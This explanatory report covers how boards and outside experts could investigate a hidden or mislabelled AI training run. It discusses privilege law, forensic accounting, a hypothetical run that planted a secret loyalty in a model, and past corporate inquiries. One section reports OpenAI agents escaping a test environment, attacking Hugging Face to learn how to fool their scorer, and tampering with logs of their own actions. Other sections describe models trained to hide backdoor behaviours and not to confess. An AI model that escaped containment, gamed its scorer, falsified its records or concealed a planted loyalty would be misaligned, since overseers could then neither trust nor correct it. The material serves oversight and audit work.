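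Accountants have no such privilege of their own under federal law, but they can come under a lawyer's. The main precedent is the Second Circuit's *United States v. Kovel* (1961). Kovel, a former tax agent who worked for a law firm, refused to tell a grand jury what one of the firm's clients had told him, and a judge sentenced him to a year in prison for contempt. The appeals court threw out the sentence and sent the case back for more facts. It compared an accountant who helps a lawyer understand a client's finances to an interpreter. But there is no privilege if the client only wants accounting work or the accountant's own advice. The court also said that lawyers cannot create a privilege just by putting "accountants, scientists or investigators" on their payroll.

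Engineers are only partly comparable to interpreters. An engineer who explains a witness's jargon to counsel during an interview is interpreting, but one who spends three weeks repeating training jobs is producing new evidence, which the company might have wanted for safety reasons even without a lawyer involved. Lawyers usually give outside experts a letter that sets out their tasks and ties them to legal advice. The letter helps support a claim of privilege, but courts also look at what the experts actually did.

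After a data breach in 2019, the American bank Capital One hired a law firm, which directed the cybersecurity company Mandiant to investigate and report to the lawyers. When customers sued, the bank tried to withhold the report as work product, meaning material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect litigation. In *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia ordered the bank to hand it over. Mandiant already had a contract with the bank for the same kind of work, and the bank could not show that the report would have been different without the prospect of a lawsuit. The bank had also sent the report to its regulators, its auditor and dozens of employees.

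A more recent ruling favours companies. FirstEnergy, an American utility, had commissioned two internal investigations after prosecutors implicated it in a bribery scheme, and its shareholders wanted the files. The trial judge ordered FirstEnergy to hand them over because he thought it had investigated for business reasons. In October 2025 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeal court, reversed his decision. According to Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit Restores Privilege Protections in In re FirstEnergy Corp Mandamus Decision*, the judges held that attorney-client privilege depends on whether a company seeks legal advice, "not what it later does with that advice". Heller, Ongun and colleagues (2025) explain in *Court Upholds Privilege in Internal Investigations* that the judges also found the files were work product, because FirstEnergy would not have investigated unless it expected legal and regulatory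 action.

The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because FirstEnergy hired law firms to advise it on its legal position, while Capital One largely reused an existing technical contract. But the rulings come from different federal circuits, and neither binds the courts of California, where many AI developers are based. A committee should therefore hire engineers who do not already work for management, under a new contract with different tasks. That would also make the engineers more independent.

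### Three kinds of accounting work

A committee can ask accountants to examine compute in three ways, each of which supports a different conclusion.

| Engagement | Who chooses the tests | What the accountants can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Financial audit | The auditor | The financial statements are free of material error, with reasonable but not absolute certainty |
| Agreed-upon procedures | The client and the accountant, in advance | What each test found, with no overall opinion |
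| Forensic investigation | The investigators, who follow the evidence | What probably happened in the events they examined |

An error is material if it is large enough to affect the decisions of people who rely on the accounts. Suppose a company spends $9.7 billion a year and its auditors ignore errors below 1 percent of that sum, or $97 million. The company could then run about 46,000 fine-tuning jobs at $2,100 each under false labels before their total cost reached the threshold. Even then, the auditors might not object, because the company did spend the money on compute.

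Agreed-upon procedures are quicker but depend on the client's choice of tests. For example, a committee could ask accountants to list every job labelled as an evaluation that saved a file larger than 100 gigabytes. If the accountants found four among 10,000 jobs, they would report the four and leave the committee to interpret them.

A forensic investigation is the best option when a board suspects concealment, because the investigators can change course when they find that a record is false. It is also the slowest and usually the most expensive option, and it does not establish that there is no misconduct elsewhere in the company.

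The strength of any conclusion also depends on access to evidence. Gomez and colleagues explain that internal auditors who see too little of it can give only "limited" assurance, which is weaker than "reasonable" assurance.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a storage engineer reports that a job labelled as an evaluation left seven checkpoints of 140 gigabytes each. Evaluations do not normally leave checkpoints. The job ran on 100 chips for seven hours one Saturday and cost about $2,100.

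On the first day, the committee's lawyers hire an outside engineering firm. A trusted administrator copies the scheduler, storage and network logs, the job's code and data, and the checkpoints to an account that only the outside engineers control. The copying starts with the records that the company will delete soonest. Gomez and colleagues include a sample audit finding in which a company purged key data under its normal retention rules before anyone investigated an incident. The engineers also hash every file and record who has handled it, so that they can later prove that nobody has altered the evidence.

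Over the next three days, the engineers check whether the job was an evaluation, as labeled. They compare the first checkpoint with the last and find that the weights differ. An ordinary evaluation would not have changed them. Network logs show the chips exchanging large amounts of data at regular intervals, as chips do when they train a model together. Storage logs show that the job read 2.4 million documents. If these average 1,000 tokens each, training a model with 70 billion weights on them would take about 10^21 FLOP, which accounts for the full 700 GPU-hours. If it had accounted for only half of that time, the engineers would have had to find out what else the chips were doing.

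The job therefore trained a model, but its label could still have an innocent explanation. Before anyone interviews the researcher whose account started the job, the investigators write down what they would expect to find if each explanation were true.

| Explanation | Expected evidence | What they find |
|---|---|---|
| A safety test that involves fine-tuning | A test plan, scores, and a model that stays in the test area | No plan or scores, and a copy of the model elsewhere |
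| Haste | Similar false labels on colleagues' jobs | Three colleagues mislabelled jobs in the same quarter |
| An AI agent started the job | A launch command in the agent's logs | No agent was using the account |
| Someone else used the account | A login from an unfamiliar machine | A login from the researcher's laptop with his security key |

The first explanation is plausible because some fine-tuning jobs are evaluations. Gomez and colleagues report that OpenAI tested whether someone could fine-tune its model gpt-oss-120b to reach dangerous levels of capability, and that METR reviewed the method. It would be accurate to label a fine-tuning job of that kind an evaluation.

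The engineers next trace the model by searching the company's storage for files with the same hash as the final checkpoint. They find one in the folder for the next product release. The safety team had tested a different version, so the committee holds back the release. Because a hash identifies only exact copies, the engineers also compare the checkpoint's weights with those of other recent models.

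Meanwhile, the forensic accountants find that the job was charged to the evaluation team's budget, which requires no approval for jobs under 1,000 GPU-hours, while any change to a model due for release needs three signatures. They also find that a vice-president approved a contractor's $60,000 invoice for the 2.4 million documents. The invoice describes them as customer service conversations. The engineers read a sample, then search the rest, and find about 75,000 documents that present one of the company's investors as unusually trustworthy.

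Those documents make up about 3 percent of the data, which could be enough to matter. Lamerton and Roger found that planted examples still produced a secret loyalty at 3.125 percent of the training data, the smallest of the three shares they tested.

The lawyers first interview the storage engineer, the finance staff and the researcher's colleagues. They interview the researcher and the vice-president last, when they can show them the records. The researcher admits he used the wrong label because approval for a release model took nine working days. He and the vice-president both say they never read the documents. The contractor refuses to say who wrote them, and the committee cannot compel an answer.

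The lawyers deliver their report in the sixth week. They conclude that the job trained a model, that the researcher knew the label was false, and that an untested model almost reached customers. They think haste probably explains the false label. They cannot establish who wrote the 75,000 documents or whether anyone intended to create a secret loyalty.

### Examining the model itself

The committee would still want to know whether the documents had changed the model's behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often an AI investigator can uncover a hidden behaviour. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3, a freely available model with 70 billion weights, and gave each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They also trained the models not to confess. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated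 each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any was right.

The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts with ordinary chat and 58 percent with the best tool. That tool used a second model to write many varied openings, which the model under investigation continued as plain text rather than as an assistant. The next best tool, at 53 percent, built on a technique from *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, in which the model writes the user's next message and may reveal there what it has learned to hide in its own replies. Tools that examine a model's internal calculations helped with some models but did worse overall than the best questioning tools.

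Success also depended on how a model had learned its behaviour. The best tool succeeded more than 80 percent of the time with models trained on documents describing the behaviour. It helped much less with models trained on example conversations, and hardly at all if those models had also gone through the stronger of two kinds of training not to confess.

A clean result is therefore reassuring but does not prove that the model is clean. Suppose that the directors think there is a 30 percent chance that the model has a secret loyalty. If the examination would detect 58 percent of such loyalties and never accuses a clean model, a clean result leaves a chance of:

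(0.30 × 0.42) ÷ (0.30 × 0.42 + 0.70) = 15 percent

With ordinary chat alone, the remaining chance would be 22 percent.

A real examination could be harder than the experiment. Sheshadri and colleagues knew the right answer, so they could tell whether one of the ten guesses matched it, but a committee would have to check all ten. Every model in the experiment also had a hidden behavior, so the results do not show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

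Investigators inside a company have an advantage too, because they can compare the model before and after the suspicious job. In the invented case, the engineers could ask both versions the same 100,000 questions about investors and read the answers that differ. A consistent shift in favour of one investor would be strong evidence that the documents had worked. If the engineers found no such shift, they might have asked the wrong questions.

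The committee can act without a firm answer. It can keep the suspicious model as evidence, remove it from the release, and repeat the fine-tuning without the 75,000 documents for about $2,100. The choice would be much harder if the documents had gone into a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Giving outsiders access to secrets

Managers may object to letting outside engineers see unreleased models. This could be an excuse, but it may also be sincere, since someone who stole the weights could use them without the developer's safeguards. In an appendix to their study of internal audit, Gomez and colleagues describe three arrangements that reduce the risk.

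| Arrangement | How it works | Main drawback in a misuse investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Generalists see policies, staff files and financial records, while technical experts see weights, test logs and security incidents | Nobody may see both halves of a clue |
| Clean room | Experts work on an isolated system without a clipboard, external drives or screen capture | Whoever runs the room can watch the inquiry |
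| Time and query limits | Experts get access for a set period and can send a limited number of queries | Access may end before a rare behaviour appears |

Tiered access works well for accountants, who can trace an invoice without seeing model weights. At least one investigator should have access to both tiers so that the evidence isn't split up.

Query limits are a bigger problem. Apollo Research accepted them when it needed to see the hidden reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models to test for scheming. Such limits may be reasonable for a planned evaluation, but a secret loyalty might appear in only one of every 100,000 conversations. At 1,000 queries a day, investigators would need an average of 100 days to see it once.

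A clean room is probably the best place to examine the model, if the committee controls the room. Gomez and colleagues recommend logging everything the experts do there, which protects the developer from theft. But a suspected executive who could read those logs would learn which models and files interested the investigators. The committee should keep the logs itself and let the company's security staff check only what leaves the room. For the most sensitive material, such as the keys that encrypt the weights, Gomez and colleagues suggest that experts work in a secure room at the developer's headquarters.

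### Whether to publish, and whether to trust a paid firm

A company that pays for an investigation may get the answer it wants, because the firm it hires may hope for more work or already sell it other services. Gomez and colleagues warn of this conflict of interest when companies outsource internal audit to firms that also sell consulting or software. The usual reply is that the committee, rather than the executives under suspicion, hires the investigators, and that a firm known for whitewashing would be of little use to the next board.

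Committee control restrains the firm more than reputation does, as long as the directors are independent and the firm has no other business with the company. Reputation is a weaker restraint because outsiders often cannot see the work, and privilege can protect a careless investigation as well as a careful one. FirstEnergy's investors, for example, failed to obtain the files of its two investigations. The full appeal court declined to hear the dispute in November 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Full Sixth Circuit Passes on FirstEnergy Investors’ Info Bid* (2025).

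The main argument for secrecy is that companies would investigate less thoroughly without it. The Supreme Court accepted this in *Upjohn*, although the lower court had worried that a broad privilege would create a "zone of silence" around corporate affairs. The argument is more convincing for companies than for their employees. In an Upjohn warning, the lawyer tells an employee that the company can disclose what she says without her consent, so privilege gives her little reason to be frank.

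A committee can publish some of its findings and keep the legal advice private. Heller and colleagues note that FirstEnergy gave its auditor only the conclusions of its investigations, and the appeals court held that this did not waive its privilege. Publishing findings is riskier than sharing them with an auditor, because a company loses work-product protection for what it discloses to an opponent.

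A board could also run two inquiries. The retailer Target did this after a data breach. One investigation examined how the breach happened, and lawyers led the other, which a court later allowed Target to keep largely confidential. An AI developer could have one team establish which models exist, what they do and whether any product contains them, and publish the results. Lawyers could separately assess liability and discipline. Two inquiries cost more than one, and shareholders or customers could use the published findings in a lawsuit.

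The extra cost is justified if a tampered model may have reached customers, because they cannot protect themselves from a problem they don't know about. In the hypothetical case, nobody outside the company had used the model, so a short public statement might be enough. It could disclose the false label, the missing safety test and the unexplained documents without naming the researcher or releasing the interview notes.

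## What have past investigations found, and how far were they trusted?

No board is publicly known to have investigated a hidden training run, so the closest precedents are inquiries into other matters. Four recent inquiries concern OpenAI's leadership, the server maker Super Micro, the chip designer Nvidia, and a cyberattack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

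| | OpenAI's leadership, 2023–2024 | Super Micro, 2024 | Nvidia, 2026 | OpenAI's agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The firing and rehiring of the chief executive | The outside auditor's doubts | Press reports about the chief executive | An attack that the victim made public |
| Investigator | WilmerHale, for a special committee | Lawyers and forensic accountants, for a special committee | Joon Kim of Wachtell, for the independent directors | OpenAI itself and two outside research groups |
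| Access | More than 30,000 documents and dozens of interviews | Staff and records inside the company | Not public | For the outsiders, about 1,300 agent transcripts and talks with staff |
| Duration | Three months | About three months | Unfinished after more than three weeks | About five weeks |
| Published | A short summary | A summary | No findings so far | Reports of 37 and 91 pages |
| Later test | Testimony at a 2026 trial | A new audit, then criminal charges against a director | Congressional hearings | No result yet from state investigations |

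### OpenAI's leadership and the missing report

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed him and Greg Brockman, the company's president, from the board. Four days later the company decided to take both men back. On 8 December a special committee hired the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened. WilmerHale read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives. OpenAI announced the results in March 2024.

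WilmerHale found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It concluded that they dismissed him because of a loss of trust, not because of concerns about product safety, security, finances or statements to investors. It also found that they had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to answer. The committee recommended that the board endorse his rehiring, and he regained his board seat.

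When the directors dismissed Altman, they announced that he had not been consistently candid with them. WilmerHale concluded that this announcement accurately described their reasons, which is a finding about what the directors believed. The published summary is only about 400 words long and omits the most important point, which is whether WilmerHale thought the directors were right.

A full report might have answered that question, but there may not be one. According to the business newsletter Tech Brew, the New Yorker found that the investigation never produced a written report. OpenAI's summary is consistent with this, since it describes several briefings to the committee but no document. Lawyers sometimes prefer to report orally because an opponent in a lawsuit may later demand anything written. Without a written report, though, nobody can check the reasoning afterwards. The judge in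 the Coinbase case, by contrast, had the special committee's 332-page report.

Altman's honesty became an issue again in spring 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Former directors criticized his honesty and integrity in their testimony, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026). An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge accepted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reports. Those claims were that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a shared vision for OpenAI to make money, so the outcome neither confirms nor contradicts WilmerHale's findings.

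OpenAI's board has also published little about the conflict-of-interest checks it introduced after Altman's return. The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman in May that the new board had reportedly created an audit committee to review potential conflicts involving directors and officers, including Altman, but that OpenAI had disclosed no details. Such a committee would be well placed to notice an executive steering compute to a company he partly owned, but outsiders cannot judge how well it works.

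WilmerHale's methods suited a dispute about trust between people. They would be much less likely to uncover a training run logged as a routine test, and the summary does not mention engineers or accountants. The board later set up an anonymous hotline for all employees and contractors, which could help uncover a hidden run. California's SB 53 requires a reporting channel only for certain employees.

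Enron's directors published far more than OpenAI's. In October 2001 the American energy company's board appointed a committee under William Powers, a law school dean, to investigate partnerships run by its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow. The committee took about three months, as WilmerHale did at OpenAI, but its report of some 200 pages became public in February 2002. It found that Fastow had made at least $30 million from the partnerships and that the board had failed to oversee them properly. Fastow pleaded guilty to fraud charges in 2004. The committee's lawyers came from Wilmer, Cutler & Pickering, which later became part of WilmerHale, so the law firm probably does not explain the difference in openness. Enron was already bankrupt when the report appeared and had little reputation left to protect, so its directors had less to lose from publishing than those of a healthy company.

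### Super Micro's clean result

Super Micro builds servers around Nvidia's AI chips. According to the company's filings, its auditor, Ernst & Young, raised concerns about governance and internal controls in July 2024. The board appointed a special committee, which hired the law firm Cooley and the forensic accountants Secretariat Advisors. Ernst & Young resigned in October, before the committee had finished, because it no longer wanted to be associated with management's financial statements.

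In December Super Micro announced that the committee had found no evidence of misconduct by managers or directors, and that the facts did not support the auditor's conclusions. The committee still recommended appointing a new chief financial officer and a chief compliance officer. Sceptics had some reason to doubt these findings, because Nasdaq had temporarily delisted the company in 2018 for failing to file financial reports, as Jacobs notes in *A Supermicro co-founder is accused of smuggling $2.5B in AI servers*.

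The committee's conclusion about the accounts has held up fairly well. In February 2025 Super Micro filed its delayed annual report, in which a new auditor, BDO, approved the financial statements. BDO also judged the company's internal controls ineffective, which supports Ernst & Young's view of them.

The committee had also examined compliance with export controls, the American rules that restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Its conclusion on that subject now looks less reliable. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder who sat on Super Micro's board, along with a manager in its Taiwan office and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. Prosecutors allege that the three men sent servers worth $2.5 billion to China through a Southeast Asian company that posed as the final customer, according to *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion* (Scannell,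 2026). They did not charge Super Micro, which said that the alleged conduct broke its policies and evaded its controls.

The charges do not prove that the committee missed anything. Prosecutors date the purchases to 2024 and 2025 and allege that about $510 million of equipment went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, according to iTnews' *US arrests Super Micro co-founder for allegedly smuggling GPUs into China*. At least a fifth of the alleged total would therefore have gone there after the committee finished. Some of the earlier orders may have been in the records while it was working.

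Even so, the alleged method would worry any investigator who relies on a company's compliance files, because Super Micro's files would have recorded successful inspections if the allegations are true. When the company's inspectors came to check on the customer, the defendants allegedly showed them thousands of non-working replicas in place of servers that had already left. Prosecutors say surveillance cameras recorded people using hair dryers to move labels and serial-number stickers. One auditor allegedly accepted photos and videos of the fakes while enjoying entertainment the customer had paid for.

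The same trick could fool an engineer checking an AI developer's inventory. Matching the serial numbers on the cases to the supplier's delivery records would not expose a dummy labelled with the right serial number. Having every machine transmit its ID electronically and run a short calculation probably would, because a dummy cannot compute.

Sun has pleaded guilty in the criminal case, according to Constantin (2026) in *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, and MLex's *Supermicro consultant pleads guilty in US to role in AI server diversion* confirms the plea from unsealed court documents. Liaw denies the charges, and Sun's plea does not establish Liaw's guilt. Prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, partly about the alleged diversion of Super Micro's products, according to Reuters' *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes*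 (2026). A special committee could have asked Nvidia for the records prosecutors sought, but could not have compelled it to provide them.

After newspaper reports of false accounting at the German payments company Wirecard, its supervisory board hired the accounting firm KPMG in October 2019 for a special audit. KPMG reported in April 2020 that it could not establish whether much of the revenue Wirecard attributed to outside partners was real. The partners had not cooperated, and KPMG lacked adequate proof of about €1 billion in bank balances. Wirecard told investors that KPMG had found no evidence of manipulation, which was accurate but misleading. Two months later the company admitted that €1.9 billion probably did not exist, and it filed for insolvency. KPMG's report had given readers reason to doubt Wirecard because it included what KPMG could not verify as well as what it could. A committee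 investigating compute should do the same, for example by listing any clusters whose logs were deleted before it could examine them.

### Nvidia's decision before the findings

On 8 November 2026 NVIDIA announced an independent investigation into press reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Jensen Huang, its founder and chief executive. Two days later its independent directors hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney in Manhattan who is now at the law firm Wachtell. Kim had helped lead the inquiry that preceded New York governor Andrew Cuomo's resignation in 2021. Another former prosecutor told Business Standard that Kim "leaves no stone unturned".

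The board, however, kept announcing conclusions before Kim had reached any. When it opened the inquiry, it said it had no reason to believe that the affair had compromised national security or Nvidia's confidential information, and it expressed confidence in Huang, according to Qazinform's *Nvidia hires US law firm to investigate Huang spy allegations*. Huang resigned on 12 November, and on 17 November the chairman told investors that the board did not intend to reinstate him. On 23 November the board unanimously reinstated him and said it was satisfied with his candour, according to IBTimes UK's *'Does Not Intend to Reinstate'* (2026).

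By then, Kim had been working for thirteen days. Nvidia had set him no deadline, but one analyst had expected the investigation to take four to six weeks, according to Head Topics' *Nvidia board hires Wachtell partner Joon Kim to probe CEO Jensen Huang*. Nvidia said the committee would finish its work and Huang would cooperate.

Critics focused on the order of events. "The board has reached its verdict before the evidence is in," Nada Kakabadse, a professor of corporate governance, said in The Straits Times' *Nvidia board’s Jensen Huang reversal raises doubts about independence, critics say*. Some also doubted that long-serving directors could be independent of the founder. Four of the board's ten members joined in the 1990s, including two venture capitalists who had invested early in the company, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia board joins Jensen Huang under scrutiny after reinstating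 embattled CEO* (2026).

In the board's defence, President Trump had urged the directors to bring Huang back, and the company needs government licences to export its chips. Fred Ashton, a competition policy expert quoted in The Straits Times' *Nvidia scandal reveals cracks in US corporate governance*, thought the board was in "an impossible position" but still wanted the directors to resign. Nvidia's shares also rose 31.5 percent on the day of the announcement, probably because investors were relieved to keep a successful executive, but the rise is not evidence about what he did. Even under this pressure, the directors could have reinstated him provisionally and let Kim determine whether he had been candid.

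By early December the committee had announced no findings, and Inside the Suits' *Cooperating with the committee investigating him* (2026) still listed its conclusion as an open question. The following points are therefore allegations, admissions or denials:

- Huang has acknowledged a relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company and Nvidia customer. They are not related.
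- US officials suspect her of working with China's intelligence services. The Justice Department has announced no finding that she spied, as IBTimes UK notes, and China rejects the claim.
- Huang told lawmakers that he did not believe he had shared sensitive information with her.
- Some senators accuse Nvidia of letting chips reach China through Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

Much of what the public knows came from Congress. On 3 December Huang testified for nearly four hours before the Senate Banking Committee. According to CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today*, he said that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia's chips into China, but blamed companies far down the supply chain. The committee's chairman said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all related records, "no matter how tangential" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia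 CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Senators also signalled that they would subpoena Nvidia's directors, who commissioned the inquiry and may have to answer questions under oath about what they knew.

The hearing also revealed that Nvidia employees visited one of Megaspeed's data centres in 2025, and that some Megaspeed staff did not want them to examine the systems. Nvidia's general counsel responded in June by putting Megaspeed on a list of companies to which Nvidia would not sell, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Huang nevertheless said in a November 2025 interview that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. He told senators that his statements had been truthful and reflected Nvidia's investigations at the time, and that he did not recall when he had learned of the ban.

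Whatever Huang knew, an inspection that finds nothing proves little if the inspectors met resistance. A board should ask what investigators could not examine before anyone repeats a reassuring result in public, as Wirecard's investors learned. The Nvidia case is less useful on technical questions because it concerns an executive's conduct and where chips went after they were sold, and Kim has not disclosed how his team is examining either.

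### OpenAI's agents and the attack on Hugging Face

Of the four inquiries, only the one into the Hugging Face attack examined what AI systems had done on their developer's own computers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills when they broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI did not realise this for about a week. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI found evidence that its agents were responsible, and it said so publicly a day later.

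On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page report. At OpenAI's request, the independent AI research groups METR and Redwood Research published a separate 91-page analysis, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI gave the two groups datasets, conversations with staff and about 1,300 agent transcripts. The transcripts included the agents' raw chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. This is much better access than outside researchers usually get.

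METR and Redwood found that the agents carried out the attack mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many news reports had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test, but the agents could already produce answers without solving the problems as intended. About 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also ran a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions.

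That tampering makes the episode a clearer example of concealment than ROME's cryptocurrency mining, in which nobody reported falsified records. OpenAI had approved the test, so the GPU-hours would probably have matched the schedule even while the agents used them for something else. Investigators in a similar case would need copies of the logs stored where the agents could not reach them.

OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July, and several important events fell outside it. On 27 June, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, which staff traced to agents using the message board, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The staff on call decided the test could continue. An internal team had noticed an agent using the board a month before the alert. On 19 July, agents broke into some of OpenAI's internal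 systems. The public has to rely largely on OpenAI's account of all these events.

OpenAI's account is more credible than a simple denial because the company disclosed the warnings it missed and admitted that some could have led to an earlier response. But a board would still want an outsider to find out who knew about the June alert, why the test continued and whether anyone told senior managers. METR and Redwood could read the agents' reasoning in detail, but the dates they were given excluded most of the human decisions.

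Forlini also found that OpenAI's report omitted the prompt (the instructions that researchers gave the agents), the kind of code and specific technical evidence that Hugging Face had included in its own report, and the examples of agents' messages that OpenAI's staff had shown at a security conference. OpenAI did not respond to her question about the prompt, without which readers cannot judge how far the instructions encouraged the behaviour. There may be good security reasons to withhold some of this material, although they would apply less to the prompt. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI earlier in the week the report came out, and other states had asked it to preserve documents, so officials may eventually see what METR and Redwood did not.

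A committee looking for a hidden training run could copy much of this arrangement, particularly the access to raw records and the separate publication by outsiders, but it should not limit investigators to records from fixed dates. METR and Redwood knew roughly when the attack had happened, whereas investigators would not know when a hidden run took place. If a seven-hour job could have run at any time in the past year, investigators restricted to one randomly chosen week would have about a 2 percent chance of getting the week it ran.

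## How do private AI developers and listed companies differ?

When Ernst & Young resigned as Super Micro's auditor in October 2024, investors learned of it within days because companies listed on American stock exchanges must report such a resignation within four business days. A private company, which sells shares only to investors it selects, could have kept the resignation to itself.

Among the leading AI developers, OpenAI is private. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed in June 2026, and Anthropic listed in November. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose predecessor Google listed in 2004. Listed companies must follow federal laws that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator, enforces. Congress wrote most of these laws to protect investors from false accounts, so they help most against misuse that costs a lot of money.

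### What a listing adds

The most useful addition at a listed company is an independent audit committee. Under SEC Rule 10A-3, its members cannot be executives, controlling shareholders or anyone who takes consulting fees from the company. The committee can hire its own lawyers and other advisers at the company's expense. It must also have a procedure for complaints about accounting, including anonymous ones from employees. An engineer who found false compute records could complain that the records distorted the accounts, without having to show a catastrophic danger, which California's SB 53 would require.

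Newly listed companies get time to meet audit committee requirements. Securities Law Blog's *Drill Down On NASDAQ Audit Committee Requirements* (2019) explains that only one committee member must be independent for the first 90 days after listing, and a majority for the rest of the first year. For Anthropic, that year ends in November 2027. In a 2024 SEC filing, Nasdaq also proposed letting newly listed companies start with one audit committee member and reach three within a year.

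Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify every quarterly and annual report. They must also tell the auditor and the audit committee about "any fraud, whether or not material", if it involves managers or staff with a significant role in the company's internal controls. They might therefore have to report a vice-president who disguised a $2,100 training run, if the disguise amounted to fraud and they knew about it.

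Section 404 requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting each year. At larger companies, the outside auditor tests them too. A newly listed company can leave both out of its first annual report, so Anthropic and SpaceX would normally publish their first assessments in early 2028. Companies with annual revenue below $1.235 billion can postpone the auditor's test for up to five years as "emerging growth companies". Anthropic did not claim that status in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), nor did SpaceX in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

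Two further rules require lawyers and auditors to report what they find. Under section 307, a lawyer who represents a listed company in securities matters and sees evidence of a serious violation must report it to the chief legal officer or chief executive. If the response is inadequate, the lawyer must go to the audit committee, another committee of independent directors or the full board. Under section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, an auditor who learns of a possible illegal act must make sure the audit committee knows, unless the act is clearly inconsequential. If the act materially affects the accounts and the company does not deal with it, the auditor must report to the board, which has one business day to notify the SEC. If the board does not, the auditor must notify the SEC.

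Listed companies must also disclose transactions worth more than $120,000 in which a director, an executive or a close relative has a material interest. At $3 per GPU-hour, the rule would apply to a chief executive who let his own start-up use a thousand of the company's chips for just over forty hours. Investors know of some dealings between Elon Musk's companies through such disclosures. For example, SpaceX bought about $131 million worth of Tesla Cybertrucks in 2025, according to The National Law Review's *SpaceX IPO Governance* (2026).

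Section 806 of Sarbanes-Oxley also protects employees of listed companies from retaliation if they report what they reasonably believe to be securities fraud or certain other kinds of fraud. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that this protection extends to employees of a listed company's contractors, whom SB 53 leaves out.

Tesla was a listed company with an independent audit committee when Musk redirected its AI chips to X, yet the public learned of it from CNBC. Disclosure rules work only if the people who prepare the disclosures know what happened and report it.

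### What a private developer can adopt by choice

A private developer can copy most of these arrangements.

| Duty of a listed company | Voluntary equivalent |
|---|---|
| Independent audit committee with its own advisers and a complaints channel | A committee with the same powers and membership rules |
| Certified accounts | The same signed statement, addressed to the board and investors |
| Tested controls | An annual test by an outside firm, which could include controls on compute |
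| Lawyers who report upward | A term in each lawyer's contract, on top of similar but narrower duties under professional ethics rules |
| Auditors who report illegal acts | An agreement that the auditor will report them to independent directors |
| Public disclosure | Regular reports to investors, or to everyone |

OpenAI has reportedly formed an audit committee to review conflicts of interest, although it has published few details. A private board could go further than the law requires of listed companies. Section 404 covers controls over financial reporting, but a voluntary test could also check whether training runs matched their labels.

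The penalties are harder for private companies to copy. An executive of a listed company who wilfully certifies a false report faces up to 20 years in prison. An executive who signed the same statement at a private company would not face that penalty, although the statement could still be fraud if investors relied on it. The general ban on securities fraud covers private companies too, and the SEC used it in 2018 against Theranos, a private blood-testing company that had misled its investors.

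Voluntary rules are also easier to abandon. A board that creates an audit committee can normally abolish it at the next meeting, even if the committee has started asking difficult questions. Investors can prevent this by making the committee a condition of their investment, so that the company needs their consent to abolish it.

### SolarWinds and the meaning of "accounting controls"

One federal rule appears on its face to require controls on compute. Section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Securities Exchange Act requires companies that report to the SEC to maintain "internal accounting controls". These must give reasonable assurance, among other things, that "access to assets is permitted only in accordance with management's general or specific authorization", and that the company compares its records of assets with the assets themselves at reasonable intervals and acts on any differences. AI chips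 are assets, so someone who used them without permission would appear to have bypassed a legally required control.

A federal judge read the rule more narrowly in a case about SolarWinds, a software company. Hackers had hidden malicious code in a product update that thousands of customers installed. In 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer. The SEC argued that measures to keep intruders away from the company's "most critical assets" counted as accounting controls, according to Davis Polk's *Mixed result for SEC in cyber disclosure case against SolarWinds*. Debevoise's *Internal Accounting Controls Claim Rejected in SolarWinds Case* (2024) notes that no federal court had previously evaluated this theory.

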